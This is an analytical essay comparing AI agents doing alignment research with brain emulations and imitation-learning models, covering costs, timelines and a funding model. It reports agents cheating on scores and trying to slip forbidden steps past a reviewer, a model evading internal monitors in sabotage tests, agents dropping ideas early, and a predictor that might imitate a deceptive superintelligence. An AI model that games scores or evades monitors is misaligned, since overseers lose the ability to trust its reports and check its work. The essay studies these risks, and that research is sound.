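In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic published a large test of the kind of work that is easiest to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour, and receive a score. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

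Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each fault. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (result after training − result before) ÷ (1 − result before)

If a model answered honestly in 60% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest one. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

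The agents reduced all ten faults. Their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the methods still worked in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

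Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than these participants.

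Another trial was closer to real use. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The comparison favours the agent because it was aiming for a high score on that audit, while Anthropic had to prepare the model for everything customers might do with it.

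The agents' success depended on quick feedback. Each attempt took only half an hour of training, so five agents could make 150 attempts in two days. If a fault appeared only after a system had worked on its own for a week, the same 150 attempts would take five agents working in parallel at least 30 weeks. Emulated researchers would have to wait just as long for the results.

### Two questions without a score

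In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no benchmark can grade. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for running the model and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

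They rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and moved on to less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time writing up a negative result.

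The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than the model. Agents kept improving when they received a score after every attempt, but made poor decisions when they had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. These failures were in ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith expected to be easier to automate than the conceptual research he worried about most.

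Two papers are a very small sample, though. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research, but they repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same weaknesses. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so six days may be a harsh deadline, although neither of the main agents used all the time and money it had.

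### AI systems in daily use

OpenAI's experience falls between these two studies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, an automated research intern. The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for such help, but these interventions suggest that the system still needs a good deal of human attention.

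The staff nevertheless use these systems heavily. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

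AI systems that can do alignment research could also make AI more powerful, and progress on that work is easier to measure. OpenAI accepts that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time about the growing dangers of faster progress. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

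### Mistakes that pass the checks

Even well-defined work needs supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to get a forbidden step past the reviewing system. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating attempts. The figure includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

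Agents could mislead people without intending to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute imagine a programme in which each generation of agents produces the evidence that the next is safe, and people combine that evidence into an overall estimate of the risk. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent were honest.

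Alignment research done by AI systems can be hard to check. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that lets the model tell it is being tested. Agents produce far more research than people can read, and some of their later arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

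Agents built from the same model also tend to share mistakes, which makes their evidence hard to add up. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is as likely to be safe as not, and then sees five favourable results, each four times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the results are independent, the odds of safety become

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

and the risk is about 0.1%. If all five depend on the same assumption and would be right or wrong together, they count as one result. The odds are then only 4 to 1, and the risk is 20%. No single experiment has to contain an error for the developer to underestimate the danger two-hundredfold.

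Some of these problems would also affect emulations. Copies of one person would share her blind spots, and many copies running at high speed would write more than outsiders could read. After decades of subjective work, the copies might rely on ideas that nobody else had learned. But if the copies were faithful, their mistakes would be more familiar. They also would not have been trained on millions of examples to win a grader's approval, although human researchers do learn what reviewers like.

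Recent news about trust in AI systems has been mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but with reasoning that is harder to monitor. OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage.

### How the plans compare

The figures for emulations in this table are the estimates for a copy with working memory and learning on 2026 hardware.

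| | Emulated researchers | AI systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | the original's record, and tests that the copy matches her | tests of the system, and checks on its work | argument for emulations; argument and some measurement for AI |
| What people can inspect | every simulated neuron, though nobody knows how to read thoughts from them | training data, internal activity and written reasoning, though the reasoning may be incomplete | argument for emulations; measurement for AI |
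| Cost per hour | about $8,000 per subjective hour, or $24,000 per working hour | about $4 to $60 per clock hour, without the cost of experiments | estimate for emulations; measurement for AI |
| Speed | at most about five times real time | 150 scored methods in two days, but no good answer to an open question in six | estimate for emulations; measurement for AI |
| Availability | none, and no faithful copy of any animal's brain | in daily use | observation |
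| Typical failure | pride, fatigue, divided loyalty, or damage from a poor copy | giving up on good ideas, cheating for a score, mistakes that people don't expect | argument for emulations; measurement for AI |

The low AI price is what Chen and colleagues paid for one agent, compared with $150 an hour for their human researchers. The high price comes from Kirgis and colleagues' run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

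None of the table's comparisons use measurements for both plans, because no emulated researcher exists to measure. An hour of an AI system's work is also not equivalent to an hour of an emulation's. On a task both could do, an AI system at $4 an hour could take 6,000 times as long as an emulation at $24,000 an hour and still cost no more, but its price is irrelevant if it can't do the task. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had the budget for twice as much work but didn't find a use for the rest.

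The case for a human copy is strongest when nobody can fully check the research. People have spent their lives learning how other people go wrong, so they can often tell when a colleague is tired or is defending a theory because it is hers. Human abilities also tend to come in familiar combinations. The AI agents could run hundreds of experiments and repair the computers along the way, but they did not notice a nine-page limit, which a person with those skills normally would. Their strengths surprised people as much as their weaknesses. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems.

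However, people can miss deception even when they are familiar with how humans deceive. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years while working alongside people trained to catch spies. An upload would also fail in familiar human ways only if it were an accurate copy.

AI systems are much easier to test than emulated researchers. If 30,000 independent trials produced no failures, a project could rule out failure rates above about 0.01%. At an hour each, these trials would cost around $120,000 with an AI system at $4 an hour and $240 million with an emulation at $8,000 an hour. Operators can also read what an AI system writes as it reasons, and Chen and colleagues had monitors read all of it. An emulated researcher would keep most of her reasoning to herself, as people do, unless neuroscientists learned to decode it from her simulated neurons.

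Developers can also correct an AI system. If it flatters its users, they can change its training and test it again within days, as the agents did with their small models. Editing an upload's values, however, would defeat the purpose of copying a trusted person. Because AI systems exist now, researchers also learn about their faults from real use, whereas they know almost nothing about how an emulated researcher would behave.

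But developers can correct only the faults that their tests reveal. If they keep training a system until it passes, it may learn to pass the tests without losing its faults, and this would be harder to notice if AI systems became harder to monitor. Disloyalty would be as hard to test for in an AI system as in an upload.

The choice therefore depends largely on how much alignment research people can check. If they can check nearly all of it, AI systems are the better choice because they are far cheaper. If the decisive steps are conceptual, a faithful copy of a good researcher would have an advantage, provided people could recognise a correct solution.

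Emulations would also have to improve on living researchers, who can already supply the judgement that AI systems lack. At OpenAI, people choose the questions and agents do much of the work. A living researcher needs no fidelity test and costs about $200 an hour, so an upload in the same role would offer only speed and the ability to be copied. Speed would be valuable if agents began producing results faster than people could evaluate them, because emulated reviewers could keep up better. But the emulations would have to exist by then, and the agents are available first.

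## Training a model to imitate a trusted researcher

Developers could also try to copy a trusted researcher without scanning her brain. They would use imitation learning to train a model to predict what she would write or decide in each situation, then run the model in her place. She would stay alive, so she could correct the model's mistakes, and developers could compare the two for years.

Like the model trained on a diary, a model trained to imitate the researcher would be a simulation of her, not an emulation. The plan therefore depends on whether the model would respond as she would to questions she has never answered.

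### Uploading by observation

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, set out a version of this plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He first argues that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one in at least one case. If someone scanned a woman's brain and ran the copy faster than real time, the copy would be more capable than she is but would still care about most of the same things. Wyeth suspects that this is essentially the only case, and that anyone who built a smarter agent that truly served her would end up building an emulation of her inside it.

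He expects a typical copy to care at least a little about its original, and thinks near-perfect loyalty is possible for some people but not all. Torture could destroy that loyalty, and so could running the copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. Even a well-treated copy would drift away from the original over time.

In a shorter post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Wyeth adds that any AI aligned with a person needs a detailed model of her values and must also care about them. He thinks making the AI care is surprisingly hard. Imitation would avoid this problem, because a faithful model of her would pursue her values by acting as she does. But the existence argument assumes a faithful copy, so it can't show that training on someone's behaviour would produce one.

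Wyeth would record the researcher's actions and circumstances, then train a new network to predict the actions. He warns strongly against starting from a large language model. A network trained from scratch probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the researcher, which would limit the damage if the training went wrong.

Predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an alien actress who has to be cleverer than the character she plays. For example, suppose the researcher picks two large primes, writes down their product and then writes down the primes. This is easy for her because she started with the primes. A model given only the product has to factorise it to predict the primes. Training a model to make such predictions well might produce a powerful problem-solver that works differently from the researcher and could behave quite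 unlike her in new situations.

Wyeth proposes to make prediction easier by giving the model recordings of the researcher's brain activity. If the recordings revealed the primes, the model would have nothing to factorise. But if they ran up to the moment she acted, the model could read off a decision she had already made. Wyeth would therefore supply older and older recordings as training went on. The model would have to fill in more of her thinking each time, and he hopes it would do this by simulating her.

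Operators could then run the model faster by giving it more computing power. Wyeth mentions alignment research at a hundred times normal speed, which he thinks would help if people could pause more dangerous AI work. Without a pause, the imitation would have to find a safe way to improve itself, because he expects ordinary AI training to produce systems more capable than the imitation with the same computing power.

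### Keeping the world out of the model

Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is making sure that the model has to predict only the person. Everything that affects her next action should already be in the data it receives, so that

P(action | brain data, what she sees and hears, rest of the world) = P(action | brain data, what she sees and hears)

When this holds, knowing more about the rest of the world doesn't improve the prediction. Statisticians say that the data "screen off" the rest of the world. But if the brain data are a minute old and a colleague has spoken to the researcher since, the model also has to predict the colleague, unless the trainers supply the colleague's words. If she spent that minute reading an AI system's output, the model has to predict the AI system.

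Older recordings therefore make the imitation more genuine but include more influence from the outside world. Trainers could compensate by recording everything that reached her senses. Wyeth says the training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and he doesn't know how hard that would be. A sealed room with a fixed library would come closest, but it would provide few examples of how she argues with colleagues or reacts to a surprising experiment.

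A commenter suggested training an AI system to model the whole world, including the researcher, and then extracting the part that represents her. This would avoid the need to screen off the world and make it easier to keep the model of her up to date. But nobody knows how to find the part of a large network that represents one person, and Wyeth thought this approach would be harder than imitation.

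### Predicting brain activity

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes a suggestion to train a large network, like those that now predict text, to predict brain activity itself. Thiergart thought a model the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 might manage this if anyone could collect enough good recordings. But she saw less reason to expect human values from such a system than from a faithful emulation. Even without any intention to deceive, training might settle on a process that matched the brain's inputs and outputs but worked differently and behaved unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple also thought the model could generalise wrongly.

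The shortage of human brain recordings also affects Wyeth's plan. He needs less data, because his recordings only have to make the researcher's actions easier to predict. Nobody knows how many neurons he would have to record to do that.

### A person who consults copies of herself

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had proposed using a hypothetical person's judgement much earlier. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write down a goal for a powerful AI without listing human values. In *Indirect decision theory*, he puts the basic idea in one line:

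U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

In the 2012 version, the judge is a particular imagined person with a computer and an enormous amount of time. The AI would act on its best guess about her verdict. Christiano considered this the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution. The definition would have to pick out the right person, and her judgement would have to remain sound through more reflection than anyone has ever done. The AI would also have to reason sensibly about a calculation far too long to run.

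In his later scheme, *Humans consulting HCH*, a person can put questions to a machine. The machine answers exactly as an imagined copy of her would, and that copy can also consult such a machine, and so on without end. A practical version would replace perfect imitation with a trained predictor and limit the number of levels. If each copy could ask ten questions and the chain stopped after three levels, answering one question would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 runs of the predictor.

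The predictor would only have to imitate short periods of work, which is much easier than imitating a career. But the scheme assumes that people can divide hard research into short pieces, and a frozen emulation would need them to do the same. Christiano notes that the whole system can't be more capable than its predictor, and he doesn't know whether it would be as capable. He also sees a conflict between safety and ability, because a person who refused to rely on answers she couldn't follow would keep the system closer to her own judgement, but the system would get less done.

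### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands decisions back to the person it imitates when it is uncertain. It starts with a list of possible models of her, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever she makes a decision. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns.

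Suppose three models remain. They assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 to her approving an experiment, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to her rejecting it. The program uses the lowest probability for each decision, so it approves the experiment with probability 0.6, rejects it with probability 0.1, and asks her with the remaining probability of 0.3.

Cohen et al. prove that the correct model stays among those consulted forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior weight and α is the cut-off for being consulted (a smaller α keeps more models). As long as it stays, the program's choices converge on the researcher's, and the program asks her for help less and less often. The paper also proves a limit on how likely any event can become, so a disaster that would have been extremely unlikely with her in charge remains unlikely with the program in charge. Unlike earlier guarantees,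 this one does not assume that the learner can start again after a failure.

The program was tested on an artificial task in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The program had about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 490 times, on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

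The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. With equal prior weights, the limit on the program's questions for the same task is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ (strictly, this limits the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking). The theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but not that this happens within a useful time.

The proof also requires one of the possible models to be exactly right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings. Nobody could write a list of programs known to include a perfect model of a human researcher. If every model on the list made the same mistake, their predictions would match and the program would not ask the researcher.

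Asking for help would also slow the imitation down. If it ran a hundred times faster than the researcher but had to wait for her on 4% of steps, it would finish only about twenty times as fast as she would alone.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each fails. Wyeth is less confident, and suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default and that someone has to solve the problem of generalisation to make it safe.

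### Asking for research nobody has written

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider using a language model as a predictor of the world. The prompt would be made to look like text from a situation in which people had done good alignment research, such as a web page from 2050, and the model would predict the rest. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote text claiming to present a full solution. The label changed what kind of document the model was predicting, but didn't make the claim true.

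The main danger they describe is that the model might predict an AI author instead of a human one. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from people in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence publishing a convincing fake. A document that claims to be a full solution is then ten times as likely to be the fake as to be human work. The model would therefore predict what a hostile superintelligence would write, and even an imperfect prediction could mislead readers.

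One of their remedies is for developers to request only what a trusted researcher might plausibly write in the next month, not a finished solution. Developers also couldn't feed each month's output into the next prompt, because a year of research that appeared overnight would look more like the work of an AI. This restriction rules out most versions of Christiano's scheme.

Developers could instead run many short requests side by side. If each had an independent 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a hundred requests would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The risk would not grow this way if the model already assigned a probability of 0 or 1 to such AIs existing and only its users were unsure which, because the requests would then be all safe or all unsafe.

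### One error in a thousand steps

Small errors matter more in a long argument. If a predictor is right on 99.9% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes a 1,000-step argument without a mistake is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. If a checker catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the error rate falls to 0.01% per step and the chance rises to about 90%. A good imitation of a careful researcher would do some of this checking itself, because she rereads her own work. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the chance is only about 58%.

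Errors can also cluster. Suppose the predictor makes no mistakes in 99% of arguments and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the rest. It is still right on 99.9% of steps overall, but the share of error-free arguments is now 99% instead of 37%. This is much better, unless the remaining 1% are the arguments on unfamiliar subjects that the project most needs.

One mistake can also take the imitator into situations that the researcher would never have reached, where its training is less useful. Cohen and colleagues cite Ross and Bagnell's result that, if an imitator has an error rate of ε in familiar situations, the limit on its total error over T steps grows as T²ε. A better training method reduces this to Tε where the imitator can recover from its mistakes. In the 1,000-step argument, an imitator that always recovers gets one step wrong on average, while one that gets every step wrong after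 its first mistake averages about 370 wrong steps.

The 99.9% is only an assumption. A commenter on Wyeth's post said that he and his friends were imitating people by giving a language model a very long prompt about each person. He called the results surprisingly good for the resources involved, but gave no measurements. Wyeth replied that prompting was even less likely to generalise properly than retraining an existing model.

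A useful way to test the imitation would be to ask it and the researcher the same new research questions, then ask her again some weeks later. The rate at which she agreed with her own earlier answers would be the practical maximum for the imitation. If she agreed with them 80% of the time and the imitation did so 60% of the time, the imitation would have reached three-quarters of that maximum. Using questions she had already discussed in print would make the imitation look better than it was.

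### Learning after the training ends

After a year of work, an alignment researcher has ideas she didn't have at the start. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that training a model to imitate her can't give it this ability to keep learning. If engineers add a program that keeps retraining the network on new data, that program does the learning, and it may not learn as she would.

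Continual learning, acquiring new knowledge without losing old abilities, is also an unsolved problem for AI systems in general. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fundamental challenge, though it offers a new method for learning from expert demonstrations. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says the field largely treats it as managing the text a model is given. An imitation that relied only on such text would have much the same difficulty as a frozen emulation with notes, although it could read far more notes at once.

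Retraining would give the imitation lasting memory, but the arguments that imitation is safe would no longer fully apply, because some of its behaviour would not come from copying the researcher. Developers could ask her to examine each retrained version before they used it, but she would have to work at human speed, and after a few rounds she might be judging ideas she had never worked through herself.

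## Deciding whether to fund it, and when

Funders of automated alignment research or imitation models can see results within months. Emulation would first require years of neuroscience, so the decision to fund it depends heavily on whether a working upload could arrive before dangerous AI does.

Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Researchers would first have to emulate a brain of under a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years, and then a mouse brain. He says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that date and could easily cost ten times more. His date is for a generic brain, so a copy of a particular researcher would probably come later. Dalrymple's date in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* is earlier, but it assumes unlimited funding.

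| Event | Date | Who says so, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's own target |
| AGI | probably 2031 to 2036 | the critics who estimated the hardware for an emulation |
| AGI | more likely than not after 2046 | another critic of emulation, who adds that nobody else agrees |
| Human uploads | before 2040 | Dalrymple, given unlimited funding |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Schons, for about $1 billion |
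| Human emulation | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons, after success with smaller brains |

The faster AGI forecasts put AGI at least a decade before the emulation Schons forecasts, though on the slowest one the two might arrive together. Someone who debated that slowest forecast with its author thought there was a little under a 50% chance that AGI would take more than 20 years, so the slow view is not absurd. But a plan that depends on both the slowest AGI forecast and the most optimistic emulation forecast has little room for delay.

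Schons doubts that AI will shorten his timeline much. Someone still has to cut, stain and image real tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that work can go. Dozens of steps depend on one another, so greatly speeding up one step may only move the delay to the next. He also warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

More money would help only slowly. The critics estimate that spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and that $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times the annual total. The field is too small to hire and train people fast enough to use that much money well, and the critics expect almost no benefit if AGI arrives within five years.

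### If AI did the neuroscience

AGI might arrive first and then build the emulations itself. The critics estimated how long this would take if thinking, software and tracing neurons cost almost nothing, leaving only the physical work:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3 to 12 months | each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
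| Testing on mice | 2 to 4 months | each attempt means scanning a brain, running the copy and comparing its behaviour |
| Scanning the person | 2 to 4 months | preparing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse copy can't learn without update rules and nobody should scan a volunteer until the method works in mice. They add up to 7 to 20 months. The critics' lower limit of about six months therefore depends on some overlap, success at the first attempt and roughly $10 billion of equipment. They think the work could easily take more than a year. Overall, they think emulation might come several years after AGI, but probably not several months after.

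A faster scan is expensive. Scanning in three months instead of a year would take 64,000 microscopes instead of 16,000. At $200,000 each, the 64,000 would cost nearly $13 billion. Even with unlimited equipment, the chemical preparation takes several weeks.

AI could save the most time on the update rules, by simulating the molecules at a synapse instead of growing neurons. Today this is very expensive. In one simulation, ten seconds of a single chemical pathway at one synapse took about 2,400 hours on a processor core. The critics estimate that a simulated measurement costs $20,000 to $2 million and a physical one $30 to $100, although a simulation records every moment and a physical experiment records only the last. Better algorithms could make simulation cheaper than physical measurement. But a project would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results, and those would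 take just as long to mature.

The schedule also allows very little testing. Observing an upload for six subjective months would add over a month, and a careful team might insist on testing the whole procedure on monkeys before using it on a volunteer, whom it would kill.

By then, AI capable of running an enormous neuroscience programme would have existed for a year or more. If people trusted it, they could have asked it to work on alignment directly. If they didn't and development continued anyway, more powerful systems would probably have overtaken the uploads before anyone switched them on.

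### A long halt

The critics think emulations might still matter in one situation, where governments recognise that further AI development is too dangerous and halt it long enough for people to build emulations and for the emulations to do useful work.

How long the halt must last depends on when it begins. If it begins late, people might have AI that is good enough to speed up neuroscience but not safe enough to develop further, and building the emulations could then take a year or two. If it begins early, human scientists would have to develop emulation with today's tools, and if they succeeded by Schons's optimistic date, the halt would have to last more than twenty years.

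AI companies have proposed a much shorter period than either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that work on the risks needed time to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. He wants researchers to use the time differently, by studying existing models, which he considers a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well.

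Two extra years would not help an emulation project that needs twenty years. If AGI-level help cut the build to twelve months, the uploads would have one of those two years left to work. In that year, twenty uploads would do a sixth of the work that living researchers in the field did in 2025.

In his next essay, at the end of November, Amodei said that as a first step Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on making AI more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, a mathematician who has criticised the race to build more capable AI, supposes for illustration that six more generations separate today's models from dangerous ones. The six waits would then total 84 days, which is less time than some neurons need to mature in a dish.

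Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for a slowdown closer to what emulation would need. His group, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

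Governments showed little enthusiasm even for the milder proposal. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's newsletter article on the reaction to Amodei's first essay, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A serious accident could change attitudes, but a twenty-year halt would still have to survive several changes of government in every country that could build advanced AI.

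### Enhancing minds first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued that alignment is too hard for people as they are, so humanity should stop developing more powerful AI for a long time, make some people considerably more intelligent, and leave the problem to them. Genetic and other biological methods are the main candidates for enhancement, and emulation is another.

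In a 2026 discussion of emulation research, one commenter preferred emulation to embryo selection because it gives quicker feedback. Parents who select an embryo for its genes wait years for the child's first useful test results, whereas a laboratory could compare an emulated mouse with a living one as soon as the emulation runs. Ordinary scientists could also judge whether the emulation was accurate, which is easier than judging whether an AI alignment theory is right. But the commenter's comparison leaves out the time needed to develop the emulation. Nobody has emulated a mouse yet, while people have been selecting embryos for years, though with at most modest effects on intelligence.

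Byrnes doubts that enhancing human intelligence would favor safety over capabilities as much as its supporters hope. More intelligent people would be better at alignment research, but also at building dangerous AI. A halt to AI development would therefore have to stay in force while they worked, and the people trying to break it might be just as intelligent.

One proposal is to enhance an upload until it becomes an aligned superintelligence. Engineers could try small changes to the emulated brain, test each version and keep the ones that improved its thinking without altering its values. If the upload ran at five times real-time speed and each change needed six subjective months of observation, ten successive changes would take about a year. Anyone who skipped the tests would move faster, so the plan works only if one authority controls the technology or everyone accepts the same limits.

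Critics think an upload is a poor starting point for a large increase in intelligence. Drugs can change someone's personality, and this would be a much bigger intervention. Engineers might find its effects harder to interpret than those of a change to an AI system they had designed. Another objection is that even if the engineering works, enhanced uploads would have far more power than anyone else, and people with that much power over others have often treated them badly. Supporters accept these risks because they think the alternative is probably extinction.

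### What $100 million would buy

The critics also built a simple model of what a donation made before AGI would achieve. It assumes a late halt, during which emulations take T months to build, and asks what the money gains by bringing them forward by D months. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability that it lasts at least t months is e^(−ht). The earlier date makes a difference only if the halt collapses between the new date and the old one, so

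gain = e^(−h(T − D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ h × D × e^(−hT)

when D is short. In a very stable halt, the gain is small because the emulations would have arrived in time anyway. In a very fragile one, it is small because the halt collapses before either date. It is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the build:

maximum gain = D ÷ (e × T)

The critics take T as 12 months and D as 0.3 months, or about nine days, for a donation of $100 million. The maximum is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The result for other halts is smaller:

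| Average length of the halt | Gain from arriving nine days sooner |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

Since nobody knows how stable a halt would be, the critics use 0.3%. They then guess that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that politics would permit a halt if they were, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in existential risk if emulations arrived in time. Altogether,

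0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. The best health charities save lives for similar amounts, so this is not an obviously terrible use of money. The critics are comparing it with other ways to reduce existential risk, and think that $100 million for emulation probably isn't worth it. They are more open to $10 million, which they estimate would save half as much time for a tenth of the money. A donation of $1 billion would save only half a month.

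The formula for collapse makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Even the ideal value of h would only triple the result, while raising all three guesses from 10% to 30% would multiply it by 27, and lowering them to 3% would divide it by 37. A funder who has followed the arguments about checking research and trusting copies can improve the first guess, but has little information for improving the other two.

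The nine-day estimate also comes mostly from judgement. The critics suppose that, if AGI arrives in ten years, all emulation research before then would shorten the later build by two months, and that $100 million would pay for 15% of that research. They expect AI to redo most of the earlier work and make it obsolete. Finding the update rules determines the schedule, and they think it is the part people are least able to finish in advance.

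The model treats emulations as useful as soon as they arrive, but a research team would need time to do its work. If the uploads needed five years of work before the halt collapsed, the relevant deadline would be 72 months instead of 12, and the maximum gain would fall from 0.9% to 0.15%.

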